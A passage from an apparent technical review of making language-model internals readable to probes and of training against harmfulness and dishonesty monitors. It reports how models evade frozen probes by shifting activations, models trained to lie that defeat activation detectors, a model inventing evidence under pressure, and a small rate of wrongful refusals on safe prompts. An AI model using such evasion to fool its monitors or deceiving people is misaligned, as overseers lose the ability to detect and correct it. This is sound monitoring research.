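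*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can do more of the detection work without new weights. Mrykhin and Malykh froze the model and trained a linear probe together with a few artificial token vectors inserted into the input. These vectors are a learned counterpart to the questions that Tillman and Mossing added in words. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.856. Across three model sizes and three datasets, the method reliably beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine cases. Five vectors contain about 20,000 trainable numbers, which leaves far less room than adapters do for learning a new detector from scratch. In eight of nine cases, the method also did better before the model had written its answer than the ordinary probe did afterwards. Before the answer is written, the detector cannot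 use its wording and must rely on the question and how the model processes it.

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and make the probe more flexible. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports that replacing a linear probe with a small neural network raised AUROC on LongFact from 0.902 to 0.953 for a frozen Qwen2.5-7B. If that held up, most of what adapters provide might already be in the activations. But the reported AUROC and accuracy are identical in every row, which suggests an error, and recall at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. As Rathmayr and colleagues point out, a multilayer probe can also compute the answer itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already computed it.

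A convincing control would therefore vary what the model knows. Before training any adapters, researchers could ask the model about each fact many times, sort the entities into those it knows and those it doesn't, and add some from events after its training data ended. If the adapters help equally on facts the model can't know, they have learned patterns from the labels, but if they help only on known facts, they draw on the model's knowledge. The researchers could then use the known facts and the same labels to fit flexible probes to the frozen activations. If a flexible probe falls well short of the adapters, that would suggest that the adapters add a computation. If it matches them, that would favor the explanation that the adapters expose information already in the activations, although the objection from Rathmayr and colleagues would still apply. Obeso and colleagues ran neither comparison.

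### Training the writer and the detector together

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) trains a model to write better answers while making its hallucinations easier to detect. The model answers questions from supplied passages, half of which lack the necessary information. A small neural network reads the model's middle layer and predicts which tokens have no support in the passages. Training adds this network's loss, with equal weight, to the ordinary text-prediction loss, and both losses adjust the model's adapters.

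For Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for separating hallucinated from supported tokens at the middle layer rose from 0.789 to 0.896. Fine-tuning on reference answers alone, without the detection loss, did not improve it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, found a similar result when they fine-tuned three models on question answering and then fitted new linear probes. With adapters, the score for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.809 to 0.864 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.753 to 0.722 on another set of questions. Adapters alone evidently don't reliably make errors easier to detect, so the detection loss matters.

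Preserving the model's ability to write reduces the detector's performance only slightly. When Ridder and colleagues dropped the text-prediction loss and trained a Qwen3-4B model only as a detector, AUROC rose from 0.927 to 0.931, and moving the detector to the last layer brought it to 0.937.

Llama-2-7B also hallucinated less after joint training, in 13% of its answers instead of 57%. Ridder and colleagues attribute this to the clearer separation inside the model. If so, joint training improved behavior that the detection loss doesn't itself reward. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two runs may have learned to imitate different text. The detection labels belong to answers written by four different models, while the text-only run used reference answers. Much of the improvement also came from declining more often. The model declined 45% of questions instead of 23%, close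 to the half that had no answer.

Some evidence counts against a simple link between reading a signal and changing behavior. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that pushing activations along a hallucination probe's direction did not correct the errors in any of them. The models may still use the signal, because a model that lacks a fact can't supply it however its activations change. Obeso and colleagues saw a few adapted models become more cautious, but only when the probe read the final layer, and they describe this as anecdotal. One such model named the wrong referee and then added that it could not confirm the name.

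Each of the two jointly trained detectors is better at finding the kind of error its labels describe. Averaged over four sets of questions, the detector from Ridder and colleagues scored 0.864 on whole answers and the one from Obeso and colleagues scored 0.831, although the Ridder detector had trained on data from one of the four sets. When there was no passage to check against, the Obeso detector scored higher, at 0.723 compared with 0.693.

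### An attempt to make lies detectable

*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post, describes a small experiment of this kind on deception. (The "most forbidden technique" is a nickname for training a model against the tools that inspect it.) Its author used code and data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to fit a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, training the probe on role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. The probe worked well on held-out scenarios and on simple statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. It did reasonably well on another set of prompted lies but failed on the insider-trading scenarios.

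The author then froze the probe and fine-tuned the model with adapters on the same role-playing examples, so that the probe would classify them more accurately. A KL term kept the model close to the original. In earlier runs without it, the model quickly stopped producing coherent text.

Detection improved on held-out role-playing examples, so the model had not merely memorized its training set. But the probe became worse at recognizing deception elicited in other ways. Halving the adapters' rank from 64 to 32 kept the improvement and recovered only part of the lost transfer. The author thinks the adapters probably learned something specific to the role-playing data, and gives this 5 to 1 odds over the alternative that they amplified a real aspect of deception that is rare in the other datasets.

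The alternative is slightly more likely than that, since deception seems to come in different kinds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. A loss that rewards detection of one type could easily strengthen features specific to that type. In either case, the result comes from a single experiment on one model with a narrow dataset. The author also kept using the original probe. Fitting a new probe to several kinds of deception would show whether the other kinds had become harder to detect or had only shifted away from the original probe's direction.

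Narrow training data may explain much of the problem. Obeso and colleagues trained adapters on thousands of varied answers, and these helped on medical questions that were not in the training data. But the vectors that Mrykhin and Malykh inserted transferred poorly, scoring between 0.52 and 0.63 when trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

### Why deception is harder

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so labels for deception need evidence about the model's beliefs. A search engine can show that a date is wrong, but not that the model knew it was wrong. *Did You Lie* examined existing models trained to lie and concluded that most lack evidence of what the model believes.

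The incentives also differ. A model that invents a citation gains nothing when a probe misses it, unless someone uses the probe's score in training. In Cundy and Gleave's setting, a lie earned more reward than the truth only if the detector missed it. Hallucination would lose this advantage as a test case if a trainer penalized flagged outputs, because an undetected invention would then earn more reward than a detected one.

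Reading the activations of the model that wrote the text matters more for detecting deception than for detecting invented facts. Another model can check a date almost as well as the model that wrote it, but it may be unable to check a statement such as "I did not use the confidential tip" if the text contains no trace of what the first model did or intended. Success at detecting invented facts is therefore weak evidence that adapters could expose a hidden intention.

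Detector performance depends on the kind of lie, even when the model is under no pressure to evade a probe. *Did You Lie* trained 13 models to make false statements and checked in their written reasoning that they believed otherwise. According to UK AISI, detectors improved with model capability across 31 open models when a prompt induced the lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. The role-playing experiment used prompted lies, which are the easiest to collect for joint training. The loss of transfer in that experiment gives little reason to expect that adapting a model on prompted lies would make it easier to monitor when it has learned to lie in training.

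## Experiments that keep chosen information readable

Some researchers train models to expose information whose true value can be computed, such as which words have occurred in a passage or where an agent stands on a grid. These experiments give cleaner evidence that training can make a chosen fact readable than experiments with hallucination detectors, where it is hard to say what the model learned to expose because the labels are noisy and nobody knows exactly what information the model had. It is less clear whether models use the facts they are trained to expose.

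### Heads that train with the model

Dingeto calls his method RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. The trainer picks one layer and a list of facts, then attaches heads to that layer to predict the facts. Each head is a linear probe that trains along with the model. The loss is the detectability training loss given earlier, with a weight $w$ on the heads' error. The results come only from fresh linear probes.

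He first tried this on small transformers that he trained from scratch on synthetic stories. Each story follows a template that gives a person, a place and an object, then a fixed sentence, then an activity and an ending. The probes read the model's activations at the fixed sentence, when it has processed the first three details but not the last two. A model trained without the heads kept the person's name, which the story uses again later, but largely lost the place and the object. When he trained with the heads, fresh probes recovered all the chosen details in all five runs (three on these stories and two on a marketplace version), and the text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The heads decoded nothing about the later details, so they were not just guessing from patterns in the template.

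Dingeto then continued pretraining Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 500 million tokens with heads at layer 6. One head predicted which words from a list of content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Another predicted which listed word, if any, was eight tokens back. The table shows how well newly trained probes could detect whether a word had occurred.

| Words on the list | Loss for the heads | Fresh probe, AUROC |
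|---|---|---|
| None (control) | None | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced, $w = 1.0$ | 1.00 |
| 64 | Unbalanced, $w = 1.0$ | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Unbalanced, $w = 0.03$ to $0.3$ | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 | Balanced, $w = 0.1$ | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Unbalanced | No gain |
| 512 | Balanced, $w = 1.0$ | 0.97–0.99 |

The unbalanced run with 512 words is the failure described earlier, in which the heads always predicted "absent." Learning to recognize a rare word would have reduced the penalty very little. If a word occurs in 1% of passages, a head that always gives it a probability of 1% has an average penalty of about 0.056 nats, so recognizing the word can reduce the penalty by at most that much. Dingeto's repair multiplies the penalty on passages that contain the word by the inverse of its frequency, up to a limit of 100. The best constant prediction is then close to 50%, with an average penalty of about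 1.38 nats, so recognizing the word can reduce the penalty by up to about 25 times as much as before.

The same weakness appeared with 64 words. Without balancing, any weight below 1.0 left the fresh probes at about the level of the control. Predicting the word eight tokens back offers no such shortcut, because no single answer is usually right. A fresh probe identified that word with 95% accuracy even at a weight of 0.03. Dingeto concludes that trainers should choose targets whose loss can't fall unless the model learns to tell the possible answers apart. The choice of layer mattered less, since heads at layer 9 also raised AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.98.

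### Checking descriptions against activations

An operator can search the text to find out whether a word occurred in the last 64 tokens, so the targets are useful mainly as an exact test of a harder task, checking another system's claims about a model's activations. Dingeto trained a verbalizer (a language model that describes an activation in words, like the Anthropic translators discussed earlier) and used probes to check its claims.

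The story experiment used a newly fitted probe for each kind of detail. If a probe was more than 90% confident and disagreed with the verbalizer, the monitor flagged the claim. If the probe was less confident, the monitor abstained. On the ordinary model, the verbalizer made 1,200 claims about details that had already appeared, and 733 were false. The monitor flagged only 27 claims, all of them false, but the probes were confident enough to check only 37% of the claims.

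After RECAP training, the probes could check 100%, and the new model's verbalizer described all the details correctly. This run therefore doesn't show that the monitor would catch false claims about those details, because there were none. Both verbalizers also made 800 claims about events later in the story, of which about 700 were false, and the monitor abstained on every one. Abstaining was correct because the activations could not contain the answers, but an operator would still have received hundreds of unchecked false claims. These figures come from one kind of story and one training run.

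Pythia provides a better test because its verbalizer still made mistakes. Of the words it claimed had occurred, 44% had, compared with 6% for the control model. A fresh probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the control. The probe flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false.

The result also held when an adversary replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones while keeping the verbalizer's own quality score high. The probe still reached 0.952 on the RECAP model, while the control probe fell to 0.508, which is no better than guessing. The adversary could edit only the text of the descriptions, so the test provides little evidence about a model that learns to change its own activations.

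On Pythia, RECAP makes information readable mainly to a linear probe. When Dingeto set a probe to find the same share of the words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of the words the probe named were correct, compared with 44 to 63% for various versions of the verbalizer. He tried a larger language model, more ways of feeding in the activations and a direct reward for true statements, but none closed the gap.

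The benefit also did not extend to words outside the list. On the next 64 words, which the heads had never covered, the probe on the RECAP model scored 0.66 and the control probe scored 0.70. In the story experiment, making some details readable made the others harder to read, though not on Pythia. Operators would therefore have to know in advance what they will need to monitor. They would also have to keep the heads during later training, because the readability fades without them.

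Two other limits are more serious. First, the only pretrained model in the experiments is Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards, and Dingeto ran most settings only once. Second, as an earlier section noted, patching the stored facts barely changed what the models did.

### Information that the model needs for its own predictions

A safety monitor often needs a fact that no single token contains, such as whether the user authorized a deletion an hour ago, or whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page the model was reading. In an experiment closer to this case, small transformers moved around a grid. Their inputs were the pattern of nearby walls and their own moves, but not their coordinates, so they had to work out their position from the history.

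The experimenter compared ordinary next-token training with three objectives that also required the model to predict further ahead. NextLat trains the model to predict its own next internal state, and the other two train it to predict several future tokens. None of these objectives uses position labels. The experimenter then froze each trained model and fitted a linear probe to decode the exact position from its activations. The probe scored about 0.71 after ordinary training and about 0.95 after the others.

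A strong nonlinear probe could not recover the missing position from the ordinary model either, so the new objectives seem to have added information rather than just rearranged it. When the models were four times larger, a linear probe recovered position from the ordinary model even less well, so the gap grew. All three objectives gave about the same result, so the kind of prediction did not matter much. The new objectives probably help because nearby walls are often enough to guess the next observation, but predicting several steps ahead requires knowing where the agent is on the map.

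An advantage of this approach over RECAP is that the probe is probably reading something the model uses, because the model keeps track of its position to help it predict. But the trainer can't choose what becomes readable. The experimenter also warns that the result isn't evidence about deception or hidden goals. A model may have an incentive not to represent these openly, and predicting the future gives it no reason to expose them. Success on a toy grid also doesn't show that the method would work for permissions or injected instructions in a real agent.

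### Giving a concept a fixed place

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose the direction that would represent a concept before training, rather than using a probe to find it afterward. They used autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild the input from those numbers. The inputs were colors, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The compressed version was a vector $z$ with four or five entries, scaled to length 1.

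The loss adds two terms to the ordinary reconstruction error. The first is $1 - z\cdot v$ for each example labeled "red," where $z$ is the example's vector and $v$ is the first axis, so training pulls red toward that axis. The second is a multiple of $(z_i \cdot z_j)^{100}$ for every pair of examples in a batch. Because the power is so high, this term affects only vectors that nearly coincide. The power equals 0.37 when the dot product is 0.99, but about 0.00003 when it is 0.9. The second term therefore spreads the colors out without fixing their positions. About 83 red labels among 96,064 training examples were enough to produce the intended layout in all 60 runs.

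If training places a concept on a chosen axis, anyone who knows the axis can read or remove the concept without fitting a probe. When Fraser and Wielopolski removed the component along the red axis (the first dimension), the reconstruction error for red rose from zero to 0.28, while lime, cyan and purple stayed intact. But when they permanently deleted the weights for that dimension, they damaged cyan as badly as red, because training had pulled red onto the dimension without keeping other colors off it. After they added a training term that pushed all examples away from the dimension, while keeping the pull on red, the deletion removed red and left cyan intact.

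A monitor could have a similar problem. If training pulls labeled examples of deception toward a fixed direction, the direction will respond to deception, but the model may also use it for other things. The repulsion term is one remedy, but it is hard to guess from networks with five dimensions how well it would work in a language model. The detailed results also come from models that Fraser and Wielopolski chose because the interventions worked most selectively on them.

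### Making the computation itself simpler

RECAP and anchoring both start from a list of concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use no list and try to make the model's whole computation easier to follow. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then connects to very few others, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

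They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, replacing the activations of everything else with their averages. These parts, or circuits, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

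The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model writes. Deleting a task's circuit but keeping the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance. The model therefore depends on the circuits the researchers read, whereas evidence of such dependence is missing for RECAP.

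Understanding a circuit also allowed Gao and colleagues to predict mistakes. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. The same inputs also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues took about a day to examine each of their three circuits by hand, and they had picked those three because they looked simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated part of this work in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. In two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the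 nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation that passes this test.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. To get around this, they suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

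Gao and colleagues propose building this kind of sparse partner for a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. A monitor would then read the partner rather than the deployed model, so it would be only as reliable as the translation between the two.

### Information that leaks into a readable part

Concept bottleneck models are an older attempt to make a network's answer depend only on the part people can read. One network takes an image and outputs scores for named concepts such as "whiskers" and "tail." A second network receives only those scores and predicts the answer, such as "cat." The scores often carry information that the concept names don't suggest, a problem researchers call leakage, so someone reading them can miss part of what the answer depends on.

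Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to score each remaining image for "is a four" and "is a five." The correct answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true labels are the same for every image, so they can't help with this prediction. Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but it was 69%.

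The information leaks because a score such as 0.02 or 0.04 reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary for "four," and this distance depends on the digit's shape. A person reads both scores as "not a four," but another network can use the difference between them. Nobody had trained the first network to pass on anything about odd and even numbers, so leakage can evidently occur without any incentive to hide information.

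*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines this kind of leakage as extra information about the task in a learned concept, compared with the true concept. *CBM-Bench* (2026) turns the definition into a score. If $\hat c$ is the network's score for a concept, $c^*$ its true label and $y$ the answer to the task, the leakage is

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c\,;y) - I(c^*;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

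where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the digit example, $H(y)$ is 1 bit and the true labels reveal nothing. An accuracy of 69% means that the two scores together reveal at least 0.11 bits.

Leakage grows when training rewards it. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least two hold. They gave a network a readable score for only two of the concepts and trained both stages together. Someone who knows the true values of those two concepts knows the answer when the values match but must guess when they differ, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. The network reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third concept. Either score alone predicted the third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75.

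Several remedies did not solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabeled score to represent the missing concept, but the network didn't use it that way consistently. They also tried forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated, but could still predict each concept from the representations of the others. Giving each concept a richer representation tends to increase leakage, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Rounding each score to 0 or 1 greatly reduces how much extra information it can carry, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded scores can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

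### Side channels around a readable part

Many designers deliberately give the second network another input, called a side channel, because the named concepts rarely contain everything the task requires. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a network depends on its side channel. They replace the side channel's content with something unrelated to the input and count how often the network's answer stays the same. Networks trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient.

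Debot and Marra then added a penalty for any difference between the answers with and without the side channel. When judging from photographs whether a person was young, one network's accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, while its largest weights moved from the unlabeled channel to recognizable concepts such as gray hair. The penalty reduces accuracy much more when the concepts are inadequate or the second network is too simple to combine them. For example, a linear network can't compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, and linear probes fail in the same case.

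*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is therefore desirable. If the list of concepts for classifying animals leaves out scales, a network without leakage will do badly on reptiles. The paper accepts leakage as long as the network still responds correctly when a person overrides its concepts. That standard is reasonable for a tool that helps a radiologist, who can correct a score and see the diagnosis change. It is less reassuring for a safety monitor, because the information outside the named concepts may be what the monitor needs to detect.

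The largest test of these ideas in a language model is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Just before the output layer, the model splits its activations into a part for labeled concepts from a library of over 33,000, a part for concepts it learns without labels, and a remainder. Researchers can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to a token's score. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the model's concept scores with the true labels, which gives the text-prediction loss less opportunity to push other information into those scores. An additional loss term discourages overlap between the labeled and unlabeled parts.

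The capability results are encouraging. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and larger versions of the design send more of their predictions through concepts rather than the remainder. The results are weaker evidence about leakage, because the term that separates the two parts removes only linear overlap. Removing linear overlap is enough for adding up contributions to the output, but Mahinpei and colleagues showed that uncorrelated representations can still share information. The split also comes after all the transformer layers, so it shows which concepts contribute to a word but not how the model arrived at them.

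RECAP's heads keep certain facts readable at one layer, but they don't restrict the flow of information. Everything else in the residual stream remains available to the layers above, as a very wide side channel. Dingeto's patching result suggests that the models rely almost entirely on that channel. A penalty like Debot and Marra's could make a model depend more on the facts that a monitor reads. But it would reduce capability on tasks that need more than those facts, and no short list of facts is enough for predicting text in general.

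## Experiments that penalize what a probe flags

Training against a monitor rewards a model for triggering it less, which may improve the model's behavior or only its score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon, Panfilov and colleagues at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, tests this on three language models and two traits, harmfulness and dishonesty. As mentioned earlier, the models evaded frozen probes but behaved better when the trainer kept refitting the probes.

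### How a training step works

The harmfulness experiments needed models that would comply with harmful requests, so Libon and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct, which rarely refuses, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the internal direction that drives refusals. For dishonesty they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

They first fitted a probe on a public dataset of labeled responses, treating every token of a harmful response as a positive example. At each training step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probe scored every token of its answers at one layer. They trained only low-rank adapters, using the hinge loss and KL term described earlier, for 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty.

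A penalty on activations can change the text a model writes because later layers compute the next token from the probed layer's output. If the state that normally precedes a harmful sentence moves toward the states that precede harmless ones, the model will tend to write something else. The model also writes new answers at every training step, so the penalty shrinks as the model stops writing text the probe flags.

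Libon and colleagues compared single probes with sets of 16. A set classifies a token as harmless only if all 16 probes do, and training requires only one probe to flag each harmful token. The harmless region can therefore have up to 16 flat sides instead of one, so they call the set a polytope. In the nonlinear version, a learned encoder transforms the activations before they reach the 16 probes.

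### Frozen and refitted probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every kind of detector. A language model assigns this score, StrongREJECT, from 0 to 1 according to how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request. The table reports results on harmful requests that were not used to choose the checkpoints. The sets of 16 are the nonlinear version. The AUROC columns give the best result across all layers for a fresh linear probe distinguishing harmful responses from harmless ones.

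| Detector used in training | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, fresh probe | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One probe, updated each step | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One probe, refitted from scratch each step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Set of 16, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
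| Set of 16, updated each step | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Set of 16, refitted from scratch each step | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Harmfulness stayed at 0.53 or higher with every frozen detector and fell to 0.22 or lower with every refitted one. It mattered much less whether the refit started from the previous probe or from scratch.

The frozen probe failed because activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together along the probe's direction until both lay on the harmless side of the boundary. The two groups stayed as separable as before. This is obfuscation in the activations, like the earlier worked example in which both clouds shifted by 3 units. Ordinary drift can also break a frozen probe, but there is no particular reason for drift to move activations along the direction that the loss penalizes.

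Refitting the probe removes the benefit of such a shift. Suppose harmful tokens score +2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the hinge loss for a typical harmful token is zero. Refitting can bring the harmful average back to +2 by raising the probe's constant $b$ by 3. The loss can then stay low only if the model stops writing harmful answers or its activations no longer separate them from harmless ones. In these runs, fresh probes could still separate the two.

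The refitted probes' directions also rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, which Libon and colleagues take as a sign that the probes were following a moving representation. The angle is weaker evidence of movement than it looks, because many different directions can separate the same two classes when the vectors have thousands of entries. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to the same unchanged model, each on a different sample of 500 responses, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

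The evidence that 16 probes work better than one is mixed. In the runs that updated the detector each step, 16 probes did better on both models. When the trainer refitted the detector from scratch, they did worse on Llama, at 0.22 compared with 0.10 for one probe. Differences of this size may be noise, because scoring the same checkpoints a second time moved some results by as much as 0.16. On Mistral, results for sets of 1 to 64 probes largely overlapped. The gap between frozen and refitted detectors is far too large to be noise of this kind.

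Refitting the probe seems to matter when gradients flow through it. When the probe's score is used only as a reward, refitting makes little difference, according to the blog post *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*.

### Honesty under pressure

For dishonesty, Libon and colleagues fitted their probes on cases where a prompt had instructed a model to deceive. They tested the result on 100 items from MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief. In one item, a user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen3-14B had stated that the animal was real, but its article invented whistleblowers and a suppressed memo. After training against 16 probes, the model offered to help with the argument but insisted that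 the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, to 0.70 with the set of nonlinear probes and to 0.75 with a set of 16 linear probes. The models kept at least 95% of their original average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 100 items, each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the test can't reliably rank the three detectors. Libon and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest MASK score and reported that score, which tends to inflate the result. They compared frozen with refitted probes only for harmfulness, so it is unclear whether a frozen dishonesty probe would also have failed.

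A probe fitted on instructed deception in the original model detected dishonesty on MASK with an AUROC of only 0.73, yet training against such probes made the model more honest on the same benchmark. This fits Nanda's view that evading a training monitor only needs to be harder than learning the desired behavior. Telling the truth is easy for a model that already knows it, and in this experiment no task reward favored lying. The result would be stronger evidence about dangerous deception if lying had been rewarded, as it was in Cundy and Gleave's setting.

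### What replaced the harmful answers

Models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused outright. At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. Some responses changed the subject, such as one that answered a request involving a bomb with a dessert recipe. Others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. One promised a strategy for posting fake customer reviews but then gave a list of bare numbers. A large share of the responses, especially from Mistral, was broken text, such as a phrase repeated over and over.

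*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which appears to describe an earlier version of these experiments, presents the same tendency more favorably by emphasizing answers that give the request a benign meaning. Those answers are reasonable, but the broken text isn't a refusal in any useful sense, and both can get low StrongREJECT scores.

The loss probably explains much of this, since no term in it rewards a clear refusal, or even a coherent sentence, when the request is harmful. Side effects on harmless requests were small. The models wrongly refused at most 6% of a set of safe prompts, although one Mistral checkpoint lost 6 points on instruction following. In the honesty runs, the answers stayed coherent and on topic.

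Libon and colleagues also tried to undo the training. Removing the refusal direction raised the harmfulness of standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed that of the checkpoints trained with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. One likely reason is that these models hardly relied on refusals. However, fine-tuning on 400 ordinary conversations raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83 in the Llama model trained against an updated set of 16 probes, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 in the standard model. Libon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the fine-tuning overrode the small correction in the adapters. A developer who used this method would therefore have to check the model again after any later fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

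### What a fresh probe can establish

Fresh linear probes on the selected checkpoints with updated detectors reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the starting models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. AUROC barely fell in the single-probe runs. In the runs with sets of 16 probes, it fell by 0.02 to 0.04 on harmfulness in all six cases in the table. A detector with more directions may remove slightly more of the information a linear probe can use.

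These figures are good news for monitoring the model, but they are almost no evidence of whether it behaves well. In the table, fresh probes did as well on models trained against frozen probes as on models trained against refitted ones, even though the models trained against frozen probes were still harmful.

A much larger experiment without any monitor in training supports the same conclusion. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary material such as general instructions and math problems. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 became noticeably more willing to help with harmful requests. Linear probes fitted on the original models still separated harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the request in every case, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. This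 was true even for a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

Cao and colleagues got a different result at the last token before the model's answer, where the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. Models that had become more compliant had lost more separation. Whether a probe's score is related to behavior can therefore depend on where the probe reads, and searching for the best layer on labeled text won't necessarily find a place where the two are related.

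The fresh probes in Libon and colleagues' main results were also trained and tested on examples from the same datasets, so they may have relied on some unrelated feature that correlates with the label there. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), for example, a refitted truth probe and a frozen one were both perfect on held-out examples in which the model was supposed to answer truthfully. On another set of trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986, while the refitted one scored 0.080, getting them almost entirely backwards. In the original examples, the true answer was always also the answer that the task called for, so it was impossible to tell from that data which of the two a probe had learned.

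Libon and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the fresh probes on other data. On two harmfulness datasets not used in training, the probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99, within 0.02 of the scores for the starting models. For dishonesty, they scored 0.99 or 1.00 on an independent set of lies. On MASK, they scored 0.72 after training against a single probe and 0.69 after training against a set of probes, compared with 0.73 for the original model. Training lowered the MASK scores only slightly, but a probe that scores at this level would be a poor monitor for the kind of lie MASK elicits.

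It is also unclear what the harmfulness probes detect. In one trained Llama model, a fresh probe applied to the dessert recipe mentioned above gave its highest scores to the token "bomb." Libon and colleagues present this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the recipe was harmless, so the probe may have been responding partly to the topic. A probe that flags alarming words would keep a high AUROC on most collections of harmful text, regardless of how training had changed the model's representation of harm.

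Success with linear probes also doesn't guarantee that other monitors keep working. In a small set of reward-based experiments, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against a probe made language-model monitors worse at distinguishing reward hacks from honest solutions, though the error bars were wide.

### Toxicity, with and without gradients through the probe

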